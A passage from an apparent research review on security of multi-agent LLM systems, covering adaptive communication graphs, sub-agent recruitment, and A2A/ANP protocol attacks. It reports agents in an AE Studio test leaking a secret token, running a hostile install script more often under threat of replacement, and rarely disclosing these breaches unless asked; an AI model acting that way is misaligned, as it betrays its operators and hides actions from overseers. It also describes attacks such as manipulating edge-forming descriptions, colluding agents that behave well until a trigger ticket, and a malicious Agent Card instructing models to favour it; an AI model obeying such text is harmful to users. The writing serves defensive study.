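|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 64.9% | 46.6% | 41.4% |
| G-Designer | 64.9% | 52.1% | 46.0% |
| AgentPrune | 69.3% | 55.3% | 53.4% |
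| TodyComm | 72.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% |

With two corrupted agents, G-Designer did no better than a complete graph on one set of questions, although it did better on the other four. Its loss of 0.3 points in the earlier test is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles agents that become corrupted during a run. TodyComm held up much better, which is the best evidence so far that a system can protect its answers by rerouting messages while the agents work.

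TodyComm's six agents beat a single reliable agent, which scored 70.6% on the same questions, only when no more than two of the six were corrupted. But a user who had to pick one of the six without knowing which were reliable would often do worse than 70.6%. On medical questions with two corrupted agents, TodyComm scored lower than G-Designer (61.0% against 67.0%). Some of the protection comes from having few connections. When the researchers limited each agent to one incoming and one outgoing edge, accuracy on MMLU with four corrupted agents rose from 64.7% to 70.6%.

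Results also depend on the attacks used to train the generator. The researchers tested a version that used Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with attackers that argued for a specific wrong answer, began at random times and made up most of the group. Accuracy was 60.1% when the generator had been trained under matching conditions, but 45.1% when it had been trained on other questions with fewer attackers, a fixed starting round and a different style of attack. Accuracy hardly changed in several tests where the training and test conditions differed less.

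### Whether adaptive graphs are safer

The case for adaptive graphs is that they can route around a bad agent, as TodyComm does. A fixed graph keeps passing on that agent's messages unless the developer adds a safeguard, such as a monitor that cuts its edges. Wibowo and Polyzos argue against adaptive graphs because nobody can analyse a graph before deployment if it doesn't yet exist, and because the generator becomes a valuable target, since whoever controls it controls every connection.

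These positions are compatible because they concern different failures. The robustness tests measure what happens to the final answer when some agents give bad answers, but they don't count harmful actions. Suppose an attacker takes over the shop's coder, which has access to the customer database. TodyComm might lower the coder's score and exclude it from the next round, and the repair might succeed without it. But if the coder copied the customer table in the round when it turned bad, the test would still record a correct answer, even though rerouting the coder's messages afterwards won't get the data back.

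The tests also use attackers whose behaviour reveals them. TodyComm scores agents by what they write, and its adversarial agents argue for wrong answers. An attacker could instead do excellent work on every ticket except those that mention gift cards. It would earn high scores, and therefore more connections and more weight in the final decision, before a gift card ticket arrived. Two agents could do this together, confirming each other's work so that neither stands out from its neighbours. In *TodyComm* several agents become adversarial in the same run, but they don't cooperate to win the generator's trust.

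Another gap in testing is how networks of honest agents handle harmful requests. Zhang, Yue and colleagues write that their system won't generate harmful content as long as the underlying model is aligned with human values, and *TopoDIM* says its framework operates within the safety limits of its models. Neither paper tested its claim with harmful requests, and other experiments give good reason to doubt both claims. In the coding tests described earlier, GPT-4o completed far more harmful tasks in a chain than alone, and AFlow's search removed most refusals without changing the model. A generator trained only on correct answers could easily favour graphs in which no agent sees enough of a request to refuse it.

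### The generator as a target

An attacker can influence a generator without breaking into it, by writing something that it reads. All the trained generators that draw a graph in advance read the task, and in the online shop a customer may have written the text of the ticket. G-Designer also reads the descriptions of agents and tools. ARG-Designer compares the task with role descriptions, so an attacker who can add a role to the pool could try to write a description that resembles as many tasks as possible. TodyComm reads the agents' answers.

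DyTopo is probably the most exposed, because its agents write the descriptions that determine the edges. Its system creates an edge from agent *j* to agent *i* when

cos(need<sub>*i*</sub>, offer<sub>*j*</sub>) > threshold

where the cosine measures the similarity of the two vectors. A corrupted agent controls its own offer in every round. If it knows roughly what the others need, it can offer exactly that and receive an edge to each of them. It can also ask for whatever it wants to learn. No agent has to believe a false claim for this to work, since the embedding model compares the texts without checking whether they are true. *TodyComm*'s comparison of methods lists no adversarial experiment for DyTopo, so it isn't known how well such an attack would work.

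A developer can answer part of Wibowo and Polyzos's objection by checking each graph before the agents use it. ARG-Designer and G-Designer produce a complete graph before work begins, so a short program could reject any graph that connects a public chatbot to the customer database. *TodyComm* already includes a mask, a list of edges that the generator can't draw. The check has to cover paths as well as single edges, because even if the mask forbids an edge from the chatbot to the database agent, the chatbot's text can still reach that agent through the coder.

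Such checks are harder when the graph changes every round. In DyTopo, agents store the messages they receive. Suppose the chatbot writes to the coder in round 2, and the coder writes to the database agent in round 3. Neither round's graph contains a path from the chatbot to the database agent, but the chatbot's text can still get there through the coder's stored messages, so the checker has to follow paths across rounds. The checker also finds only structures that the developer already knows to be dangerous, and it can't estimate the harm rate of an unfamiliar graph that breaks no rule.

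### A test that would decide it

To settle the dispute, a tester would keep the agents, tools, tickets and attacks the same and change only where the graph comes from. Three versions of the system would separate the main explanations:

- **Adaptive:** the generator draws a graph for each ticket.
- **Shuffled:** each ticket runs on a graph that the generator drew for a different ticket.
- **Fixed:** every ticket runs on one graph with about as many agents and edges as the adaptive system uses on average.

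The shuffled version uses the same mixture of graphs as the adaptive one, so a difference between them shows the effect of fitting the graph to the ticket. A difference between the shuffled and fixed versions shows the effect of using varied graphs. For a system such as TodyComm, the tester should add a version that stops redrawing the graph after the second round, before any agent turns bad. If that version does as well as the full system, the protection doesn't come from rerouting.

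The agents would need tools that can do damage in a closed test environment, such as a refund function and a database with invented card numbers. The tester would measure the share of runs in which the system completes a harmful action and the share of tickets it resolves. Without the second figure, a communication network that stops the agents from getting anything done would look safe.

Each version would face four attacks. In the first, a randomly chosen agent is corrupted, as in TopoDIM's test, to imitate an accident. In the second, the attacker sees the graph and chooses which agent to corrupt, probably the best-connected one. The third uses two colluding agents that work normally until a particular kind of ticket arrives. In the fourth, every agent starts out honest, and the attacker tries to change the graph by hiding text in the ticket.

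The hidden text in this last attack could cause harm by changing the graph or by misleading the agents directly. As with the message filter, the tester can separate the two effects by running the altered ticket on the graph saved from the clean ticket. If the harm increases when the generator also reads the altered ticket, the increase comes from the change of graph.

The adaptive system may well do better against some attacks and worse against others. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a corrupted agent leads to harm in 10% of runs with the adaptive system and 25% with the fixed one, while hidden text leads to harm in 30% and 12%. If a share *f* of attacks corrupt an agent and the rest use hidden text, the adaptive system is safer when

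15*f* > 18(1 − *f*), so *f* > 55%

The answer would then depend on which attacks the shop faces. A public help desk that accepts text from anyone might be better off with a fixed graph, while a company that worries mainly about a faulty agent from a supplier might prefer an adaptive one.

This test would have to be larger than those done so far. A tester needs about 680 runs of each version under each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. The tester should spread these runs over several separately trained generators, as with searched workflows.

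The developer would also have to repeat the test after further training, even if the graphs stay about the same size. When Phuong and colleagues trained ARG-Designer further on graphs that had solved their tasks, its graphs still averaged three agents but became more repetitive. One set of roles, a maths solver with two programming experts, came to make up about a third of the graphs on each of four maths benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.1% on one of those benchmarks and fell from 75.2% to 62.6% on another.

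## Experiments with agents that recruit others and choose their own roles

A tester with access to a trained generator can calculate how likely it is to form a particular graph. When agents choose their own roles and create their own helpers, the graph depends on many decisions that the models write out in ordinary text. The tester can't practically calculate its probability in advance, and has to run the system many times and count how often each graph appears. The biggest experiment with such agents measured only the quality of their work, but a few smaller ones have tested security.

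### Four rules for dividing up work

Dochkina reports more than 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Of the eight coordination rules she tried, the four introduced earlier differ mainly in what an agent knows when it takes on a role:

| Rule | What an agent knows | Model calls for *N* agents | Quality, 8 agents (GPT-4.1-mini) | Quality, 16 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
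|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that one agent assigned to it | *N* + 1 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | *N* | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others say they intend to take | 2*N* | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | *N* | 0.503 | – |

A separate language model scored each solution from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential groups therefore averaged 14 points out of 16 and Coordinator groups about 12.3.

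More freedom did not always lead to better work. Sequential beat Coordinator by 14% in one experiment and Shared by 44% in another, the pilot with the smaller model. Coordinator also beat Shared by 27% in that pilot.

Dochkina thinks that Sequential does best because finished work is more informative than plans, intentions or old roles. That is plausible, but Sequential agents both choose their own roles and read one another's work, while Coordinator agents do neither. A group that worked in a fixed order with assigned roles would show how much each difference matters. The effect was much smaller in a narrower comparison between free and fixed roles with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with free roles, and GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower.

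She concludes from the GLM-5 result that weaker models need a rigid structure. But GLM-5 also scored 12.2% higher under Sequential than under Coordinator, almost as large a gain as Claude's. One model that does better with freedom in one setting and worse in another is weak evidence for a general threshold.

The agents didn't keep fixed roles. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and 16 agents used 115 in just ten tasks. Their hierarchies stayed shallow. Dochkina measures depth as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, and the average rose from 1.22 on the simplest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents sat out the task, leaving about 140 to do the work, and the result was no better than with 64.

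These experiments don't measure safety, because nobody attacked the agents or gave them harmful requests. Dochkina does define a risk score that covers compliance failures and errors, but reports it only as part of a composite index, with a weight of 15%. In separate tests on groups of 32 agents, Dochkina removed agents at random, removed the best-connected agent, or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents. These changes resemble accidents more than attacks, and quality recovered within one iteration each time.

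The Sequential rule might be quite vulnerable to attack because each agent reads everything that earlier agents produced. With 16 agents, this creates 120 one-way channels. A corrupted agent that goes first reaches all 15 others directly, while one that goes last reaches none. In *NetSafe*, an agent that spread false information reduced factual accuracy more when it had direct links to everyone than when it was at the end of a chain. A tester could check whether this also holds for the Sequential rule by placing a corrupted agent in each position in turn.

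PentesterLab (2026) describes another performance experiment, in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them choose where to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents specialised, shared tools and reviewed one another's findings. Agents given separate assignments found largely different vulnerabilities from this group. If letting agents choose their work changes what they find, it may also change what they damage, so a safety test that assigns the work could miss harms that occur when agents choose it.

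### What an agent decides when it creates another

The agents in those experiments could change roles but could not create new agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop.

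Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, says its Kimi K2.6 system can run up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in the previous version. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of an orchestrator that a company trained to coordinate sub-agents. The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents that work in parallel, but don't disclose whether the companies trained the coordination itself.

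The orchestration rewards in Zhang's survey cover speed, whether the orchestrator split the task correctly, and how well it combined the results. None of them measures harm. Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop in the 84 works surveyed, which run to May 2026.

A safety tester also needs to know what the new agent may do. In *When Child Inherits*, the four things that each new agent receives settle the following:

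- **Role:** which tools and services it may use.
- **Capabilities:** whether it may create or terminate agents, delegate work, read memory, send messages or talk to the user.
- **Memory:** whether it receives all, some or none of the parent's memory.
- **Lifespan:** whether it exists for one bounded task or persists.

The paper then sets three conditions for a secure system. By default, only an agent's parent or the main agent may terminate it. A new agent may read no more of its parent's memory than its memory setting allows. And its access must stay within the resources that the developer has authorised for its role:

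Access(*b*) ⊆ *τ*(*ρ*(*b*))

Here *ρ*(*b*) is the role of agent *b*, and *τ* gives the resources for each role.

This last condition works only if the developer has a list of roles. A system whose agents invent thousands of role names, as Dochkina's did, will keep producing roles that aren't on the list. The developer could deny all access to agents in unlisted roles, but that would stop much of the work. Or a model could match each new role to a listed one, but then an agent might get more access by choosing a different name for its job.

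The three conditions also don't compare the new agent's access with its parent's. Suppose the online shop's reviewer can't read the customer database, but creates a database specialist whose role allows it to. The specialist stays within its role, so the system meets all three conditions. Yet the reviewer can now get customer records by asking the specialist for them, and so can an attacker who controls the reviewer.

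A developer could close this gap by giving each new agent only the resources that its role allows and its parent also has. But the specialist was created to read the database, and this rule would prevent it from doing so. A reasonable compromise would be to require separate approval whenever a new agent would get access that its parent lacks.

### Two security tests that allow new agents

Two evaluations in the audit by Yang, Xu and colleagues let agents create other agents: *When Child Inherits* and a study of an auditing tool called Agent-BOM. Both use OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents.

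*When Child Inherits* demonstrates four weaknesses in a standard OpenClaw installation:

- New agents can inherit memory without proper restrictions.
- The framework doesn't limit a new agent's resources to those its task requires.
- The parent's and child's memories can diverge after creation, so the child may act on outdated information.
- A sub-agent can terminate another sub-agent that it didn't create.

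The researchers wrote a working attack for each weakness and confirmed the results with models from five more vendors. They therefore attribute the weaknesses to the framework rather than to any particular model.

Because of the first weakness, an instruction can pass from one agent to another without appearing in a log of their messages. Suppose a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction, and the shop's planner reads the complaint without acting on the instruction. If the planner later creates a coder that inherits its full memory, the coder receives the instruction without any agent sending it in a message, so the shop's hypothetical filter, which checks only messages between agents, would not catch it.

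*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-BOM, a tool for reconstructing such paths after an attack. It builds a graph with one layer for lasting components, such as models, prompts, tools and stored memories, and another for events in the run, such as goals, decisions and actions. An investigator starts from a suspicious event, traces it back to its source, follows its effects forward, and checks permissions along the way.

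Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on four staged attacks and report that it accurately reconstructed the attack chains. Together, the attacks covered ten security risks from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. In one attack, false information entered memory during one session and led an agent to misuse a tool in a later one.

According to the audit by Yang, Xu and colleagues, *When Child Inherits* compares different relations between agents but observes only final outputs, while the Agent-BOM study records the full execution but makes no such comparison. Both studies start from attacks that the researchers designed. They show that recruitment can spread an attack and that an investigator can trace it afterwards, but a developer can't learn from them how often an orchestrator creates an unsafe helper during ordinary work.

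### A forum that agents could choose to join

Agents can also extend their network by joining an existing group. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, AE Studio tested this at an internal hackathon. Coding agents running on nine different models had to fix a bug in a pricing service. Each had a private authentication token and explicit instructions to keep it secret.

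The agents could ask for help on a forum with 24 other AI agents. In return for help, the forum's members demanded the token and asked the coding agent to run an installation script. The results were:

| Condition | Agent posted the token | Agent ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile forum, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum not mentioned to the agent, 49 runs | 6% (3 runs) | 10% (5 runs) |

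The last row comes closest to a free-running test, because nobody pointed the agents to the forum. They opened it in 80% of runs and signed up in 59%, or about 29 of the 49. If all five agents that ran the script had signed up, then about 17% of those that joined ran it. The overall rate is the product of the two probabilities:

0.59 × 0.17 ≈ 0.10

A developer can reduce either factor, for instance by blocking unapproved forums or isolating the machine where agents run code. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, recommends keeping secrets where the agents can't reach them, which would prevent the token from leaking whether or not an agent joined.

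The experimenters planted the token and populated the forum with agents that made the demands, so the results concern only the newcomer's choices. They don't show whether a group of honest agents would admit a malicious newcomer. The comparison with an ordinary forum also doesn't show that the number of agents mattered. Testing a hostile forum with only one member, which made the same demands, would separate the effect of the group from the effect of the demands.

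The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate at about 6%. The providers' content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results for those two are incomplete. Agents ran the script in 34% of trials when the experimenters told them that another agent would replace them if they failed, compared with 19% without the threat.

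Few agents reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 agents that shared the token, eight mentioned it voluntarily and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 mentioned it voluntarily and 109 admitted it when asked. These counts are too high to come from the 181 trials alone, so they presumably include other runs. A developer who relied on the agents' own summaries would have missed more than 80% of each kind of breach.

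In *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the experimenters decided whom each agent dealt with. They gave agents 210 workplace tasks under 16 combinations of messages from a supervisor, messages from other agents, and long-term memories. Each influence could encourage safe behaviour, encourage unsafe behaviour or stay neutral. Across six models, agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when no influence encouraged unsafe behaviour, 60.1% when two did, and 50.3% when all three did.

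A test like this estimates how much harm follows once an agent is connected to harmful agents, but not how often that happens. Three harmful influences led to fewer disclosures than two, so a tester also can't predict the combined effect of several influences by adding up their separate effects.

### Training models to work in groups

How a company trains a model may affect both whether the model joins a group and how it behaves afterwards. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises several interviews with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. He said the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

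Brown called this very difficult to train. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He said the approach started to work mainly because the models became more general and powerful. They now create their own structures for each task.

This kind of training could make older safety results unreliable because it may change how often agents contact others and how they respond to messages. Understanding AI asks what will happen when agents that have learned to collaborate meet strangers on the open internet. They might treat a stranger's demand like a teammate's request, or they might have learned to tell the two apart.

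The forum test can't settle this, because it compared models that differ in many other ways. OpenAI could run the test on versions of the same model saved before and after group training. If the later version signed up more often or gave away more tokens, the training would be a likely cause.

It's unclear how much developers gain from very large groups. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit for the result and had no evidence that so many agents were necessary. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also describes, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 was faster, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

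The risk may grow faster than the speed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a "stepping on toes" parameter of between 0.5 and 0.7. In the usual economic model, the speed of a group grows as its size raised to this power. With a value of 0.6, ten agents work about four times as fast as one, and 100 agents about 16 times as fast. Now suppose, hypothetically, that each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in a run. The chance that at least one does so is

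1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.0% for ten agents, and 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5% for 100.

Going from ten agents to 100 would then make the work four times faster and harm more than nine times as likely. Real agents aren't independent, since they may correct one another's mistakes or copy them. An experiment that varied the size of the group and counted harmful runs would show whether correcting or copying has the stronger effect.

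### What experiments on recruitment should measure

These experiments should record which agent recruited which, when, and with what instructions. Zhang has published a machine-readable format for such records, with events for creating an agent, delegating work, sending a message, using a tool, returning a result and stopping. If the shop's database specialist deletes a table, the tester could use the record to find the decision to create that agent, copy the system as it was at that point, and compare runs with and without the agent.

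To evaluate permissions, the tester needs to know what the parent agent could access, what access the new agent received, and what it used. Two especially informative figures would be the share of new agents with access that their parent lacked and the share of permissions that new agents never used. The conditions in *When Child Inherits* also suggest direct tests. A tester can put an invented card number in the parent's memory, create an agent that should inherit nothing, and check whether that agent can repeat the number. The tester can also instruct a new agent to use a tool outside its role or to terminate an agent that it didn't create.

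Depth should count generations of agents, separately from the number of agents. Three hundred sub-agents may all report directly to one orchestrator, while a much smaller group may have several generations. Depth matters because each agent must pass on the restrictions it received. If each parent passes on the rule "do not read card numbers" 95% of the time, the rule would reach an agent in the fifth generation only 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77% of the time. Dochkina measures depth by which agents depend on one another's work, rather than by which agent created which. A tester should report both measures.

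The tester should run each task several times from the same starting state, because groups that organise themselves very differently can get similar scores. In Dochkina's groups of 64, quality on the simplest tasks averaged 0.964 with a standard deviation of only 0.039, even though agents in her free-role experiments kept inventing new roles. For recruitment, the tester should report how often each kind of helper appears, how its permissions vary, and how much the harm rate differs between runs.

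The number of runs matters more than the number of agents, because agents in the same run share instructions, memories and mistakes. Suppose that a run has 300 agents and that the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1. For estimating the average harm rate per agent, statisticians would divide the number of agents by

1 + (300 − 1) × 0.1 = 30.9

Ten runs with 300 agents each would then provide about as much information as 97 independent agents, not 3,000.

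## Security tests of open agent networks

When an agent creates a helper inside its own system, the developer can record which agent created it and what it is allowed to do. A helper from an open network comes with a description that its operator wrote. Researchers have studied how attackers can abuse these descriptions and the protocols that carry them. However, none of the four main studies varies how often agents join and leave.

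### How strangers connect

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, divide an interaction under version 1.0.0 of the A2A protocol into six stages. If the online shop's planner needs an outside database specialist, the stages run as follows:

1. **Discovery:** The planner fetches the specialist's Agent Card, often from a standard address on the operator's web domain, and decides whether the agent suits the job.
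2. **Authentication:** The planner proves its identity by a method that the card specifies, such as a key or an access token.
3. **Initiation:** The planner sends a message that describes the repair. The specialist replies at once or opens a task with its own identifier.
4. **Execution:** The specialist works and sends updates. The planner can't see its reasoning, its tools or any helpers it uses.
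5. **Interruption:** The specialist may pause to ask for more information or new credentials, any number of times.
6. **Termination:** The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

The first edge runs from the specialist to the planner. It forms during discovery, when the planner, a language model, reads the text of the card. The specialist's operator can therefore influence the planner before it delegates anything. Delegation then adds an edge from the planner to the specialist.

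An agent's card has 14 possible fields, eight of them compulsory, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). The compulsory fields include the agent's name, description, connection details and skills. The optional ones include its operator, login methods and any signatures. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for these fields, defines skills as "largely a descriptive concept". A skill entry is therefore a claim about what an agent does well, and it doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

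The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is more decentralised than A2A. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a caller can start from a readable name and look up the agent's decentralised identifier, which no central registry has to issue. A document linked to that identifier supplies the keys for checking the agent's identity and the locations of its services. A separate Agent Description lists what the agent offers and which functions others can call. A2A gives tasks and conversations identifiers that help match replies to requests, while ANP leaves more of this matching to each application. Under both protocols, operators write their own agents' descriptions.

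### What a signature proves

A2A lets operators sign their cards but doesn't require it, and a signature protects only the clients that check it. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and signature checking separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains.

A valid signature ties the content of a card to a key. If the planner can identify the key's owner, it can verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. If a company claims on a signed card that its agent never stores customer data, the signature is valid even if the claim is false.

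Whether a signature proves who wrote an agent's card depends on where the client gets the key. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a check that fetches the key from an address supplied with the signature. If a client trusts any key it finds this way, an attacker can sign a card with a new key, supply that key's address and pass the check. Lotfi and colleagues propose that outside parties certify an agent's skills, and that clients accept certifiers' keys only from sources they already trust.

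### Weaknesses in the protocol's rules

Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that the A2A specification permits. They used Claude models to turn its text into 929 formal statements and built a finite-state machine from the 283 that describe states or steps. The machine has 37 states, which are the conditions an interaction can be in, and 76 transitions, which are the permitted steps between them. The models then searched the machine for sequences of steps that would defeat one of the protocol's security goals. The researchers assumed that everyone, including the attacker, follows every rule and turns on every optional protection.

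The search produced 17 candidate weaknesses, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 and confirmed 11. Of the remaining five, four were false alarms and one was a duplicate. When the researchers instead gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed verification.

The map clearly helped, but it's unknown how many weaknesses the method missed. Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15) and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that the method finds. The reported score follows only if recall is 100%:

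2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) ≈ 0.846

The score therefore treats the weaknesses that the method found as the complete set.

They describe three of the 11 in detail:

- **Conversations have no owner.** An agent can keep a history across several tasks, but the protocol doesn't tie that history to the client that started it. Another client that knows its identifier could get answers based on someone else's data or add misleading material.
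- **Identity doesn't travel along a chain of delegation.** Each agent knows only its immediate caller. If an agent far down the chain asks for credentials, the user can't tell which agent wants them, and a malicious intermediary could keep them.
- **Nothing verifies skills.** An agent can claim a skill it lacks, receive confidential data and return invented results.

In machine-checked models, all three weaknesses remained with A2A's existing protections and disappeared with the proposed fixes. Lotfi and colleagues reported the first two to the protocol's maintainers and are working with them on changes. Another of the 11 weaknesses, "SSE Post-Revocation Leakage", is directly relevant to members leaving a network, though the paper doesn't describe it in detail. In this case, a live stream of updates leaks information after someone has withdrawn access.

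No agents ran in this study, so it gives no estimate of *r*, the probability of harm. Its advantage is that the results apply to any system that follows version 1.0.0 and don't go out of date when the network's members change.

### Misleading cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their search would have missed agents listed only in private registries. Two people read all the cards and, after settling ten disagreements, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation. The card passed the format check, and a signature would have shown only who wrote the instruction.

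There is some evidence that the wording of an agent's description can influence whether a model chooses that agent. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model chose between cards describing agents for 106 flight-booking tasks. When two descriptions had similar lengths but different tones, the models picked the more positive one about 98% of the time. The test was small and used old models, but it suggests that an operator could change *p*(*G* | *x*), the probability that graph *G* forms for task *x*, by describing its agent more favourably.

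Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the 310 real cards to see whether a filter could catch misleading ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also 14 of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of the cards it flagged were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also 129 benign cards.

The researchers then made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign cards, one for each type of attack. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one original. On another 260 invented attack cards, the detection rate ranged from 25.8% with Mistral Nemo to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, so a filter's effectiveness depends heavily on the model it uses.

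An attacker on an open network can also keep trying. If each new card had an independent 3% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who submitted 23 cards would have about an even chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.97<sup>23</sup> ≈ 0.50

Near-identical cards would tend to fail together, which would lower this figure, but an attacker who learned from each rejection could do better. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave to future work the study of attackers who change their cards over time. They measured whether models recognise misleading cards, not whether the cards mislead an orchestrator.

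### From a protocol breach to harm

*A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks on official A2A demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. Two get agents into the network with fake cards or with cards that omit some of the agent's capabilities. Two others tie up the system with endless loops or unfinished tasks. Another tricks an agent into fetching internal data, and the last returns a file that runs code in the user's browser. Several attacks succeeded in every trial.

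The success rate for fake cards should be compared with chance. An agent had to pick the one genuine card out of 11, so an agent that chose at random would fail 91% of the time. With only one fake card, it would fail 50% of the time. Testers who report this kind of attack success rate should therefore also report the number of fake cards.

Li, Chu and colleagues measured the effect of hidden capabilities by putting one agent that had them into an otherwise benign system and comparing performance on ordinary tasks. This measure would not detect the harm from an agent that secretly copied customer records while doing its job perfectly.

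Liu, Gai and colleagues traced each attack to the outcome of the task. They tested A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), in which a central service registers agents and routes their messages. They used 975 pairs of tasks, with 3 to 11 participants in each task. The two tasks in a pair differed only in something that a malicious participant controlled, such as its own description.

In one finance task, a malicious service writes its description so that a coordinator will ask it whether someone has approved a payment. The protocol is breached when the coordinator selects that service. If a later agent checks the official records and holds the payment, the breach has no consequence.

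Breaches and consequences can give opposite rankings, as these results for ANP with the model GLM-5.2 show:

| Type of breach | Breach succeeded | Successful breaches that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's message gets more authority than it should | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| A message or task takes an unauthorised route | 66.7% | 100.0% |

Messages with too much authority changed the outcome in roughly 7% of tasks, and unauthorised routes did so in about 67%. A tester who counted only breaches would prioritise the less harmful type. The ranking reversed under A2A, where the same model produced consequences in 91.7% of successful breaches involving messages with too much authority and 75.0% of those involving unauthorised routes.

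Liu, Gai and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether an agent has the authority to have its message used in the proposed way. On finance tasks with the model MiniMax-M3, the guard lowered the average breach rate from 86.1% to 53.8%. The share of successful breaches with consequences fell from 65.5% to 31.2%, but task completion also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

Their results on identifying attackers matter most for removal, because a network can't expel an attacker that nobody has identified. When a model was used to identify the responsible agent from the protocols' own logs, its average F1 score was 29.7%, and for ANP it was zero. With extra records linking each agent's selection to the messages it sent and their effects, the score rose to 95.5%. The researchers could collect all these records because they ran every agent. On a real open network, the records would belong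 to several companies, one of which might be the attacker.

### Who joined and who left

| Study | Did members come and go during the test? | Did independent parties run the agents? | Did it test removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | No agents ran | No agents ran | One weakness concerns withdrawn access |
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | No, they judged a fixed set of cards | The 310 real cards came from public websites, but the agents themselves weren't tested | No |
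| Li, Chu and colleagues | They added hostile cards and agents, but none of the six attacks involves turnover | No, they used demonstration systems | None of the six attacks involves it |
| Liu, Gai and colleagues | No, the pool of candidates was fixed | No, and all agents in a run used the same model | No |

The wider literature has the same gap, since nearly all of the 44 evaluations that Yang, Xu and colleagues audited kept membership fixed. Expelling a member is a defence, and only 16 of the 44 test a defence as well as an attack.

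The closest existing result comes from Liu, Gai and colleagues, who tested, among other risks, the reuse of old cards, messages or results when they are no longer valid or in the wrong task. Under A2A, these attacks breached the protocol at least 97.6% of the time, and between 87.1% and 90.0% of the breaches changed the outcome. An agent that leaves a network could leave behind the same kind of outdated information.

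### What churn does to a result

If 5% of members leave each day and others replace them, about half of the tested members remain after two weeks and about a fifth after a month. The turnover matters little if the newcomers resemble the members they replace. But a network that starts to handle payments may attract more attackers than it did during the test.

The number of attackers present also depends on how quickly the network removes them. In a network with steady turnover, the average is:

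hostile members present = hostile arrivals per day × average days each one stays

A test with one permanent attacker measures what that attacker can do, but not how many attackers an open network will contain. Suppose 50 agents join a directory each day and 2% of them are hostile, so one attacker arrives each day. If detecting an attacker takes six days and removing it takes four more, the directory will contain about ten attackers at any time. Cutting the removal time to one day would reduce this to about seven. If removal still took four days but 10% of newcomers were hostile, there would be about 50.

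Turnover could also make a network safer, since an attacker that soon leaves has less time to win trust. Whether it does so depends partly on how the network treats newcomers. Suppose the network expels an agent after its third bad job. An attacker could do two bad jobs, leave and return under a new name with a clean record. Restricting all newcomers would limit this, but it would also keep useful honest agents out of work. (One operator may also hold several false identities at once.)

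An agent's reputation can also become outdated, because its name and past record stay the same if its operator replaces the model behind it or an attacker takes over the operator's website. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider such a takeover more serious than a new malicious provider, partly because it exploits trust that the organisation has already earned.

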